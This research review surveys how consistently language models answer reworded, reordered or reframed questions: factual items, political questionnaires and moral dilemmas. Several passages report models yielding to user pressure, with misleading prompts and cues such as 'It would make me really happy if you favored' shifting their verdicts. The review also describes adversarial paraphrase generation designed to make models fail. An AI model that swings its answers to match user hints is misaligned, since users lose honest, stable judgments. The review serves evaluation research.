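Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between consistency and accuracy among larger models, those with more than 15 billion parameters. However, nobody had yet checked their paraphrases by hand. Every added paraphrase produced more conflicting answers, which they take as a sign of quality, but paraphrases that changed the meaning would have the same effect.

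Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, which allows a comparison by size within one model family. On GSM8K, the disagreement rate fell steadily from 47.6% for the smallest model to 16.5% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. There was no such trend on SimpleQA. The smallest model had the lowest rate there, 8.2%, because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. The largest had a rate of 35.5% and answered only 4.2% correctly.

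Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, also found that size improves consistency more in calculation than in recall. The test gives each question in three wordings, with eight option orders for each, and measures how much accuracy varies between the wordings. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the average standard deviation was about 11 percentage points on general knowledge and 12 on mathematics, converted from Choi's logarithmic scale. With 405 billion parameters, it fell to about 10 on general knowledge and 7 on mathematics.

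These figures aren't ordinary rates of inconsistency, because Choi kept only questions that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered with full reliability in one or two of the three wordings, but not in all three. Training for consistency can also reduce accuracy. After Choi trained the same model to restate each question and check its answer against a paraphrase, it became more consistent on both kinds of question, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

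Reasoning at length before answering seems to reduce mismatches when there is something to work out. With reasoning switched on, the mismatch rate of the largest Qwen-3 model fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, its rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, and rates rose for four of the six model sizes. Reasoning lets a model recheck its arithmetic, but it can't supply a birth date the model never learned. The comparison is a little rough because the graders could agree on fewer of the reasoning model's answers (840 SimpleQA questions instead of 1,024).

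Lunardi and colleagues tested an older form of reasoning, which did worse. They had models write out five lines of reasoning for each question and took a majority vote on the answers. Accuracy usually improved by less than three points, and consistency fell by about 7%.

### How secure is a fact the model gets right?

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested only questions that a model had already answered correctly. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but produce wrong answers. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original question. The table shows how often GPT-5, the most recent model in these studies, failed on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly. SimpleQuestions and PopQA are collections of short factual questions.

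| Question set | One paraphrase | At least one of five | Expected from five independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 27% |

Small models did much worse. On SimpleQuestions, a single paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B fail 40.1% of the time. For 86.7% of the questions it had answered correctly, at least one of five paraphrases made it fail.

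Everyday failure rates should be lower than these, because people don't choose their words to make a model fail. Some of the failures may also not be real, since the training rewards any paraphrase that gets past the judge and draws a wrong answer, including one that changes the meaning too subtly for the judge to detect. The last column, calculated from the first, suggests that GPT-5's failures cluster on particular questions. If rewording were equally likely to cause a wrong answer on every question, five paraphrases would have found many more failures. GPT-5's answers seem quite stable for most of these facts and unstable for a minority, even though its initial answers were all correct.

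Asking the same question again doesn't reliably identify the loosely held ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly 30 times out of 30, yet its accuracy fell to 33.8% once misleading material appeared in the prompt. They propose asking about related facts as well. For a question about who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, these might concern the person's career. The score multiplies the proportion of correct answers to the main question, $p^*$, by the geometric mean of the proportions for the $m$ related questions:

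$$S = p^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{1/m}$$

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues used prompts in which other speakers gave or hinted at a wrong answer. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters had previously answered questions about all the tested facts correctly every time. With the misleading prompts, its accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 25.7 points on the 35% with the lowest. The experiment tested resistance to pressure from misleading text, not to rewording, so a high score may not mean that an answer would also stay the same when the question is reworded.

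## Political opinions and survey answers under rewording and reordering

Findings on political questionnaires conflict more than findings on factual questions. In 2023 and 2024, some researchers found that a survey's layout largely determined a model's answers, while others found that large models were about as consistent as people. Both findings are probably right for the models and prompt changes tested. Newer studies suggest that a model can change many individual answers and still keep roughly the same average political position.

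### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Early studies gave models large opinion surveys and reported whose views the answers resembled. Moore and colleagues point out that most of this work assumed the models had consistent values to measure.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, challenged the method. They gave 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer letter, then repeated the question with the options in other orders. If a question has $k$ options and each takes every position equally often, a model that responds only to content should choose the letter A with probability $1/k$. The excess is the model's A-bias:

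$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. Base models, which have not had the further training that teaches models to answer questions, gave answers that were spread almost evenly over the options once averaged over the different orders.

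A model that always chooses A with complete certainty produces an even spread across reorderings, because each option is labelled A equally often. An even spread therefore doesn't mean that the model was undecided each time. Either way, the content of the options has little effect on the choice.

However, the census questions are a poor test of values. They ask about things like the respondent's sex, health insurance and recent births, and a language model has neither a true answer to these questions nor an opinion about them, so one would expect the layout to determine its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did find a related problem in the opinion surveys used in earlier studies. Models appeared to agree most with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread, as one would expect if the models' own answers were close to evenly spread.

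Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used opinion questions from a Pew Research Center survey panel. They collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Their changes to the questions included some that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors and swapped letters. The answers of all nine models changed significantly after at least some of these.

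The effect was larger in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. Tjuatja and colleagues compared these models with their base versions in 29 settings where both changed significantly, and the RLHF model changed more in 23 of them. Its shift was 81% larger on average. But the RLHF models were less sensitive to leading questions, such as ones that begin "Wouldn't you agree".

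Some of the noise was severe. One version scrambled the middle letters of every longer word. Kamal and colleagues later found that with lighter spelling noise, 92% of answers to value questions matched the most common answer. A shift can also be statistically significant but small.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, the same 62 statements that Kamal and colleagues used. According to Moore and colleagues, Röttger's team found a few models fairly inconsistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Changing the instruction that came with each statement changed both the answers and the model's position on the compass.

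### Large models compared with people

Moore and colleagues tested the assumption directly, expecting to find inconsistency. They had GPT-4 write questions about controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, along with paraphrases and translations. The full set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting each paraphrase as a question and translated topics more than once. Without the translations, there are 3,793 questions on 180 topics, or roughly 760 distinct questions in about five wordings each.

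They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, across translations, and between multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The main results cover GPT-4o and open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the probabilities a model gave to "supports" and "opposes" moved, on a scale from 0 for identical answers to about 0.46 for complete reversals.

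They also recruited two groups of people in the United States. One group of 84 answered related questions about a topic, and another of 81 answered all the paraphrases of a question. The table gives the results for related questions on controversial American topics.

| Respondent | Mean topic inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
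| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base version | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights, while the base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1. People's scores were uneven in a similar way to the chat version's.

The questions on a topic differ in meaning, as the moral and legal questions about euthanasia do, so these scores don't measure the effect of rewording. Some of the inconsistency in the table, for both people and models, comes from positions that have more than one part. Moore and colleagues also tested paraphrases, and again found the large models at least as consistent as people.

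Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison probably overstates human inconsistency, because people could only answer yes or no. Someone who is almost evenly divided has to switch from one answer to the other, while a model in the same state can shift its probabilities slightly. When they used a measure based only on final answers, the difference between people and models shrank. The participants were also paid crowdworkers who took a median of two and a half minutes, so they may not have thought carefully about topics such as euthanasia.

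The base model's low score may come from giving every question close to even odds rather than from having stable values. Such a model's answers hardly move when the question changes, and this measure counts that as consistency. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, provide some evidence for this from the next version of the model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Across seven political statements, its base version usually stayed close to even odds. It gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 41 points for the trained version.

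Moore and colleagues contradict themselves about how training affects Llama 3's consistency across paraphrases. In the text, they describe the chat version as about 33% less consistent than the base version, but in the corresponding chart's caption, they call Llama 3 the one exception to base models being more consistent. The caption is probably right, because the sentence in the text also contrasts Llama 3 with "all other chat models", which are less consistent than their base versions. That contrast makes sense only if Llama 3's chat version is more consistent, so they probably wrote "consistent" in that sentence where they meant "inconsistent".

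### Why controversial topics look less consistent

Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. With related questions, the chat version of Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial topics, while the difference for GPT-4o was about 17%.

The design of the questions may account for some of this. In the English questions about the United States, "yes" means support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that answered yes to everything would nearly always appear to support national parks, so it would look consistent on that topic. On animal rights, the same model might answer yes both to a question about supporting factory farming and to one about giving animals the same rights as humans, and so appear to change sides.

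This problem doesn't affect the paraphrases, because a yes to a reworded question means the same as a yes to the original. The models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics when questions were paraphrased, so the difference is probably real, though the scores for related questions may exaggerate it. If GPT-4o answers opinion questions about national parks almost as consistently as it would answer factual questions about capitals, then an answer isn't unstable just because it is a matter of opinion.

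### Why the early results conflict

Moore and colleagues favour model size as the explanation. Earlier studies found inconsistency mostly in smaller models, and Moore and colleagues left most models below 34 billion parameters out of their main results because these models struggled with multiple-choice questions. Some of the small models they tried, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, tended to choose options in certain positions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise found that the bias towards the answer labelled A was strongest in small models.

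The studies also changed the prompts in different ways. Moore and colleagues reworded the question and randomized the order of the options, so that a preference for one position in the list would not consistently favour the same stance. Röttger and colleagues also changed the surrounding instruction and the answer format. Kamal and colleagues found that changes in presentation had much larger effects than changes in wording, so a study that varies presentation should find less consistency, even with the same models.

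Finally, the measures differ. When two options are nearly tied, a changed answer counts as a small movement in Moore and colleagues' measure but as a full change of position in a questionnaire scored on final answers. Answers to the Political Compass Test can also change in degree of agreement without switching sides, while most of Moore and colleagues' questions allow only two stances.

Size is the weakest of these explanations. Haller and colleagues took seven statements about political attitudes from a questionnaire for Swiss voters, automatically generated 50 paraphrases of each, and measured how much the probability of "yes" varied. The second column of the table gives the standard deviation in percentage points when the model saw only the statement. The other columns give the result when the prompt first showed 60 other questions from the questionnaire, with either random answers or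 those of a Swiss member of parliament.

| Model (trained version) | Statement alone | After random answers | After a politician's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

With the statement alone, the spread rises with size among the three Llama models. The largest model doesn't necessarily change its answer most often, because larger models tend to give probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, so each change of answer moves the probability further. But a spread above 25 points requires some paraphrases to move the probability of "yes" across 50%, so at least some answers must have changed.

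In one case, the 8-billion-parameter Llama disagreed with "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures" but agreed with a rewording in which a person who had not committed any crime didn't need to be anxious. Few readers would consider these different political positions.

A rough conversion lets us compare these spreads with the factual results. If a model were almost certain of every answer, a spread of 30 points would mean that about one paraphrase in ten got the less common answer. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave an unusual result for between 2% and 10% of the wordings of a factual or mathematical question. By this conversion, the largest Llama would be at the top of that range on political statements. The models and scoring differ too much for this comparison to measure the gap, but it gives no sign that political answers are far less stable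 than factual ones.

The answered examples reduced the spread for every model. For OLMo, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama, random answers worked about as well as real ones, which suggests that the examples mainly taught these models what kind of answer to give, and that some of the instability comes from the answer format. For the two larger Llamas, especially the largest, real answers reduced the spread further than random ones did. A consistent set of answers may let a larger model work out what the politician who gave them would say, but then the model is closer to imitating a person than to giving its own opinion.

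The paper's printed formula for the spread mistakenly omits subtracting the mean, so a model with a strong but perfectly steady lean would get a high score. The error is less serious than it looks, because the reported numbers can't have come from that formula. The base version of OLMo answered no to everything in the test with examples and differed from the politicians by an average of 51 points, yet its reported spread is only 1.9.

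### Single answers and average positions

Researchers often care more about whether a model leans left or right overall than about its individual answers. An average can stay the same even when many of the answers change.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports how the Political Compass Test calculates its scores, which the researchers worked out by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. They found that 18 of the 62 statements determine the economic score, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Changing the answer to one of these statements from one end of the answer scale to the other changes the score by 1.11 points on average.

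Suppose a model gives the most left-wing answer to 12 of the 18 economic statements and the most right-wing answer to the other six. If all statements count equally, its score is about −3.3. Now suppose two rewordings of the questionnaire each reverse six answers.

| Version | Left-wing answers | Right-wing answers | Answers changed | Economic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 6 | | −3.3 |
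| Rewording with three changes each way | 12 | 6 | 6 of 18 | −3.3 |
| Rewording with six changes to the right | 6 | 12 | 6 of 18 | +3.3 |

Both rewordings flip 33% of the model's answers, but only one changes its political score, moving it from the left to the right.

If the changes are random, they cancel only in part. When each answer has an independent chance $f$ of reversing, a model with an original score of $x$ has an expected score of

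$$E[x'] = (1 - 2f)\,x$$

because a model on the left has more left-wing answers to lose. With a flip rate of 10%, the score in the example would move from −3.3 to about −2.7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from one rewording to the next. The model would nearly always stay on the left, although its exact score would be unreliable.

A longer questionnaire makes the average much steadier. Suppose a model votes for 60% of 2,701 motions, and then 10% of its votes flip at random. About 270 votes would change, but the expected share of motions it votes for would only fall to 58%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. With that many questions, a stable average is weak evidence that the individual answers are stable.

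An average of many answers is more stable when the answers change at random than when they shift in the same direction. A new instruction may cause such a shift, for example by making the model more willing to agree, so the stability of the average has to be tested.

### Does the average hold in practice?

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 answers from 11 models to 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They presented each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version that expressed the opposite view. They combined these with ten ways of asking for a response, including one with no instruction. Most answers were free text, which another model classified as agreement, disagreement or neither.

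Scores ranged from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Because the test included opposite versions of the statements, a model that agrees with everything scores near zero instead of appearing to have a political position. None of the trained models moved to the right under any instruction, although the strength of their left-wing lean varied.

The base models were much less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 came out moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt asked it to please respond. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have reported a clear political lean without seeing that its direction depended on the wording.

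However, some instructions changed the task by asking the model to decide whether a statement was true, which is an odd thing to ask about a value. Khatun and Brown's experiment had the same problem. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier wasn't confident about them. If a model's vaguest answers are also its least consistent, this would make the model look more consistent than it is.

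An appendix gives a cleaner check of rewording, using paraphrases written by Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4. Across the nine models listed, scores on the paraphrased statements moved by an average of about 0.06 on a scale spanning two points. The changes ranged from 0.005 for GPT-4 to 0.15 for a trained version of Falcon with 7 billion parameters. Some of this movement is probably random variation, since the models' answers were sampled.

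*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used far more questions, including 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian parliamentary motions. Models voted for or against each motion, then voted again under reworded versions of the voting instruction. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed some of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini remained highly stable. The models' overall positions and their agreement with the parties stayed much the same under every version.

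The same study suggests why some models are steadier. The two GPT models nearly always gave one of the two votes a probability close to 100%, while several of the small models were often much less certain. We would expect this pattern if consistency depended more on the margin between the two probabilities than on whether a question concerns a value. But the more certain models are also the more capable ones, so capability could explain their steadiness instead.

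How consistent GPT-3.5 appeared depended on the test. It was highly stable in the voting experiment, but its probability of "yes" varied by 25 points across the Swiss paraphrases, and Faulborn and colleagues found it the most sensitive of their trained models to the choice of instruction. The three studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Still, calling a model consistent or inconsistent about politics is risky without naming the prompt change and the answer format.

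Chen and colleagues also told the models which party had proposed a motion. This adds information, so a changed vote isn't necessarily inconsistent. They measure the effect as the percentage of motions that gain the model's support minus the percentage that lose it. If naming a party makes a model start supporting 200 motions and stop supporting 200 others, the measure is zero even though 400 votes changed. Most models became less supportive when the motion supposedly came from a right-wing conservative party, so in that case the changes didn't cancel out.

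Debevc and colleagues made the widest range of changes. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other features of the prompt. Their analysis separates two reasons why a model's score $C$ might vary over the prompts $s$:

$$\operatorname{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

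The first term is the variation that would remain if the same prompt were repeated. It arises because the model spreads its probability over several answers, and it serves as a retest baseline. The second term is the variation from changing the prompt.

Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, as in earlier studies. But the instruction, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the score, so a single run of the test could misrepresent a model's position. The social score, which depends on 43 statements with smaller weights, varied about as much in total as the economic score. The models were less certain of their answers to the economic statements, but the prompt affected those answers less.

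An average close to the centre is especially hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues reordered the options so that guessing and always choosing the first option both average out to zero. The smallest models scored near the centre, and they warn against reading this as moderate politics, because it may only mean that the statements had little effect on the answers. A model like that would have a very stable average position across prompts but almost no consistency on individual statements.

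A model's average political position should therefore be compared with its accuracy on a whole factual test, not with its answers to individual factual questions. Accuracy on a whole test can be just as steady as the average position. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA stayed steady while many of its individual results changed.

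## Moral judgments when a dilemma is reworded or reframed

A moral dilemma tells a story, so it gives researchers more to change than a political questionnaire item, which is usually a single sentence. Some of those changes can affect what the right verdict is. Suppose a man writes that caffeine makes his girlfriend anxious, that she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and that she was upset when he asked whether she was sure. He wants to know if he was in the wrong. If he adds that it was raining, that is a surface edit, and the verdict should stay the same. If he adds that for years he has criticized what she eats and drinks, that is a morally relevant edit. A different verdict may then be reasonable, and a model that ignored the new detail would be judging badly even if it looked consistent.

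Models change few of their moral verdicts after surface edits to a dilemma, and they change their answers to reworded factual questions at similar rates. Most of the larger figures for inconsistency come from edits that may justify a new verdict, or from measures that count a whole set of answers as inconsistent if one differs.

### Small edits and paraphrases

The story about the tea is a real post from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from the forum. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that it needed more information. A model's reference verdict on a post was the one it gave most often in three runs.

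Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited the posts. Its surface edits removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. The table gives the flip rates for these edits, for cues that push towards a verdict, and for changes in how the story is narrated.

| Model | Three reruns not unanimous | Surface edits | Cues | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
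| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits seem to change roughly 2% to 5% of verdicts beyond what a rerun would change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits do little more than a rerun, but they use the first column as the noise floor, and that column measures how often three runs fail to agree. A flip rate compares one verdict with another, so its baseline should be lower. When three runs split two to one, only one run departs from the usual verdict, and only two of the three possible pairs differ. Depending on which of these is counted, the matching baseline is between 3% and 5.5%. The gap is clear for GPT-4.1, with 7.3% of verdicts flipping against a baseline of at most 2.6%,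 but there may be no gap for DeepSeek V3.

Some of those extra flips may be justified, because removing a sentence can remove a detail that matters to the judgment, even if the central conflict remains. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and found the central conflict intact in every one.

Chandak and colleagues provide a cleaner test with 50 clinical dilemmas, because they paraphrased only the phrases that express a value. In one dilemma, doctors must decide whether to keep a very premature baby with severe brain bleeding on a ventilator, as the parents ask, or to provide comfort care. The paraphrases came in five strengths, from changing about a fifth of the words in a phrase to changing all of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version ten times.

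The flip rate stayed below 9% at every paraphrase strength, compared with a 3% baseline for reruns, and paraphrase strength accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in flip rates. A statistical test found no significant difference between the paraphrases taken together and the reruns ($p = 0.58$), but such a test can miss an effect confined to a few cases.

In both experiments, the flip rates are within GPT-4.1's range on reworded factual and mathematical questions. The comparison is rough because the scoring differs, but careful paraphrases of moral cases show no sign of a large gap in consistency between values and facts.

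### Reordered options and relocated instructions

Reordering the options should never change a verdict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether it does using MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each offer two courses of action. On the 680 scenarios classed as highly ambiguous, reversing the options changed 14.3% of the verdicts of Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model trained to follow instructions. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun with the options in their original order, because the model was run at a temperature of 0.7.

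They then trained the model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself preferred. Its flip rate fell to 6.6%. Without any training, four worked examples in the prompt reduced the original model's rate to 2.1%, and even arbitrary examples reduced it to 4.3%. Such minor help removed most of the instability, which suggests that much of it came from the model's uncertainty about the task. Haller and colleagues found something similar when they put answered questions before political statements.

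Training made the model more consistent on some tasks but did not improve its judgment. When the researchers presented everyday disputes from both sides, the model sided with whoever was narrating in 44.0% of cases after training, compared with 45.3% before. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When asked which of two arguments was better, it became less consistent, changing its preference with the order of presentation on 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30%.

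The comparisons of arguments also show that order matters more when people rate the two arguments almost equally good. Reversing the order changed the preference of a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma-4 on 16.6% of these pairs, but on only 2.6% of those where people strongly preferred one argument. For the small model before training, the figures were 35.1% and 22.7%.

Where the instructions appear shouldn't matter either. But when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved them from the user's message to the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed. The share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, but that also gives the model a chance to think, so a new verdict may be an improvement.

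They conclude that the procedure affects verdicts more than anything in the story does, but they compare samples with different mixes of verdicts. The 100 unedited posts in this test were split equally among four verdicts. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a much larger share of posts whose verdicts would flip easily after any change. It is unclear how much this inflates the 22.5%, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits.

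On a larger sample with the same balance of verdicts, the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking also changed their judgments, with flip rates of 17% to 23%.

### A change of narration

Rewriting the posts from the first person to the third had the largest effect of any edit, flipping 27.3% of verdicts. It's debatable whether those verdicts should have changed. A person describing his own quarrel chooses what to include, so a reader may reasonably discount his version, whereas the same account in the third person looks more like established fact.

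That explanation can't account for most of the flips, because the other version in this category kept the first person. It only removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", yet 21.3% of verdicts still flipped. Switching to the third person therefore seems to add only about six points. The rest may come from removing the forum's conventions. Most verdicts on the original posts favoured the narrator, as readers' verdicts on the forum also tend to, and a model that recognizes the format may partly be repeating that pattern. In the rewritten versions, models blamed a single party less often and more often blamed everyone or no one.

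The procedure may also be flawed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the evaluation prompts as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another. If the instructions changed along with the narration, they caused some of the 24.3%.

The flip rate also depends on how many verdicts the scoring distinguishes. Going from "everyone is at fault" to "the narrator is at fault" counts as a flip, although the narrator is to blame either way. Across all the edits to the posts, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, but only 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. If the only verdicts had been "to blame" and "not to blame", the flip rate would have been about 7%. The share of flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame differed greatly between models, at 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5.

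Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often. The printed rates for the separate verdicts are too high to be consistent with the 12.4% average, so only their order is usable. A model was also more likely to flip after an edit if its verdict on the post varied more over repeated runs, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The correlations are modest, but both results fit the idea that flips are most likely when a model is nearly split between verdicts.

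### Cues and arguments

The next group of edits adds a sentence that favours one side. Some of these sentences, such as "They've done this kind of thing before", give new evidence about the other party, and a model may be right to change its verdict in response. Others, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", only state the user's opinion, which is a form of user pressure.

Cues of both sorts changed 10.8% of verdicts on the Reddit posts. In the case of the tea, three of the four models blamed no one when the narrator ended with a question, but blamed him when he instead ended by saying he had done nothing wrong. Over the whole collection, such self-justification increased the proportion of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and reporting that other people blamed him increased it by 4.3 points.

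In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used cues to push models toward one option or the other in each choice. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning. In one test, the model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. A cue might be "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, and a matching cue named the other group. The other two tests used BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices.

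| Test | Average shift after a cue | Average shift after a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

These are net changes in how often a model chose one of the options. As in Chen and colleagues' test of party names, opposite changes cancel out, so the flip rates may be higher. The shifts after a cue are 5 to 14 times as large as those after a rerun, so chance can't explain them.

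Most of the cues should not have changed the models' choices, since a user's happiness is no reason to save the old instead of the young. But the tests made the models unusually easy to sway. There is little reason to save five left-handed people over five right-handed ones, so a model forced to choose may follow any hint in the prompt. For BBQ, Blandfort and colleagues also removed the answer "unknown", so a model could no longer decline to pick a group. The most extreme result came from DeepSeek without reasoning, which chose one age group 47% of the time with no cue. Adding a sentence about which group a thoughtful assistant would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

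Some of this sensitivity did not show in average scores. In 44% of the rescue-test cases and 39% of the BBQ cases where a model had no detectable preference between two groups, cues toward one group worked significantly better than cues toward the other. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% in the rescue test and 10.5% in BBQ went in the opposite direction to the cue, but almost none did in DailyDilemmas. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these reversals. Reasoning made models less responsive to a user's preferences and emotional appeals, but more responsive to worked examples in which the smaller group was saved.

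In a further experiment, which added whole arguments, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradictions in up to 78% of pairs of answers, though this figure should be interpreted cautiously. Their paper, *Incoherent by Design?*, used four scenarios and three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). For each scenario, they wrote three prompts reflecting each of three ethical traditions, translated the answers into formal logic and checked for conflicts between them.

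The 78% comes from one scenario, in which a person lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Seven of the nine pairs of answers about it conflicted. For duty-based ethics as a whole, 25% of pairs conflicted. The printed averages are 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, but the figures for the individual scenarios average 19% and 8%.

The prompts also differ in what they ask the model to judge. One describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule and asks the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to honesty in the second, so opposite answers would be consistent. In the published example of a conflict, Llama gives no firm verdict in either answer and says both times that the lie may be compassionate. The answers count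 as conflicting because one makes the verdict depend on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm, a difference few readers would call a contradiction. Each prompt was also answered only once, so we can't tell how many conflicts would have appeared from running the same prompt again.

### Reversing what is at stake

The largest change to a case reverses the values in it, as when Chandak and colleagues switch which of two treatments a patient prefers. Models changed their answers in 23% of such reversals, which shows that their consistency under paraphrase did not come from ignoring the value-laden parts of the case.

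It's hard to say what the right rate would have been, because other considerations remain in the case and a doctor may still advise against what the patient now wants. But a rate of zero would have been a bad result, even though it would have meant perfect consistency.

The 25 physicians who answered the same 50 cases often disagreed, and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Each physician saw each case only once and in one wording, so the votes show how much doctors differ from one another but not how consistent each doctor is. A model's recommendations can also be consistent within one version but change between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 46 of the 50 cases, but its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six.

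### Do separate judgments fit together?

A model could give the same answer to every rewording of a dilemma and still make choices that contradict one another. To test for this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 "ladders", each a series of seven outcomes that become steadily better or steadily less bad. They had 16 model configurations compare each step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the two options in each order half the time. A better outcome should win at least as often as a worse one:

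$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$$

where $p_t$ is the proportion of comparisons that step $t$ wins against the same unrelated outcome. Here the choice is allowed to change from step to step, but only in one direction.

On average, the full order held in 59.5% of the sequences, with models ranging from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The ladders were clear enough, since the models chose the better step 97.3% of the time when they compared two steps of a ladder directly.

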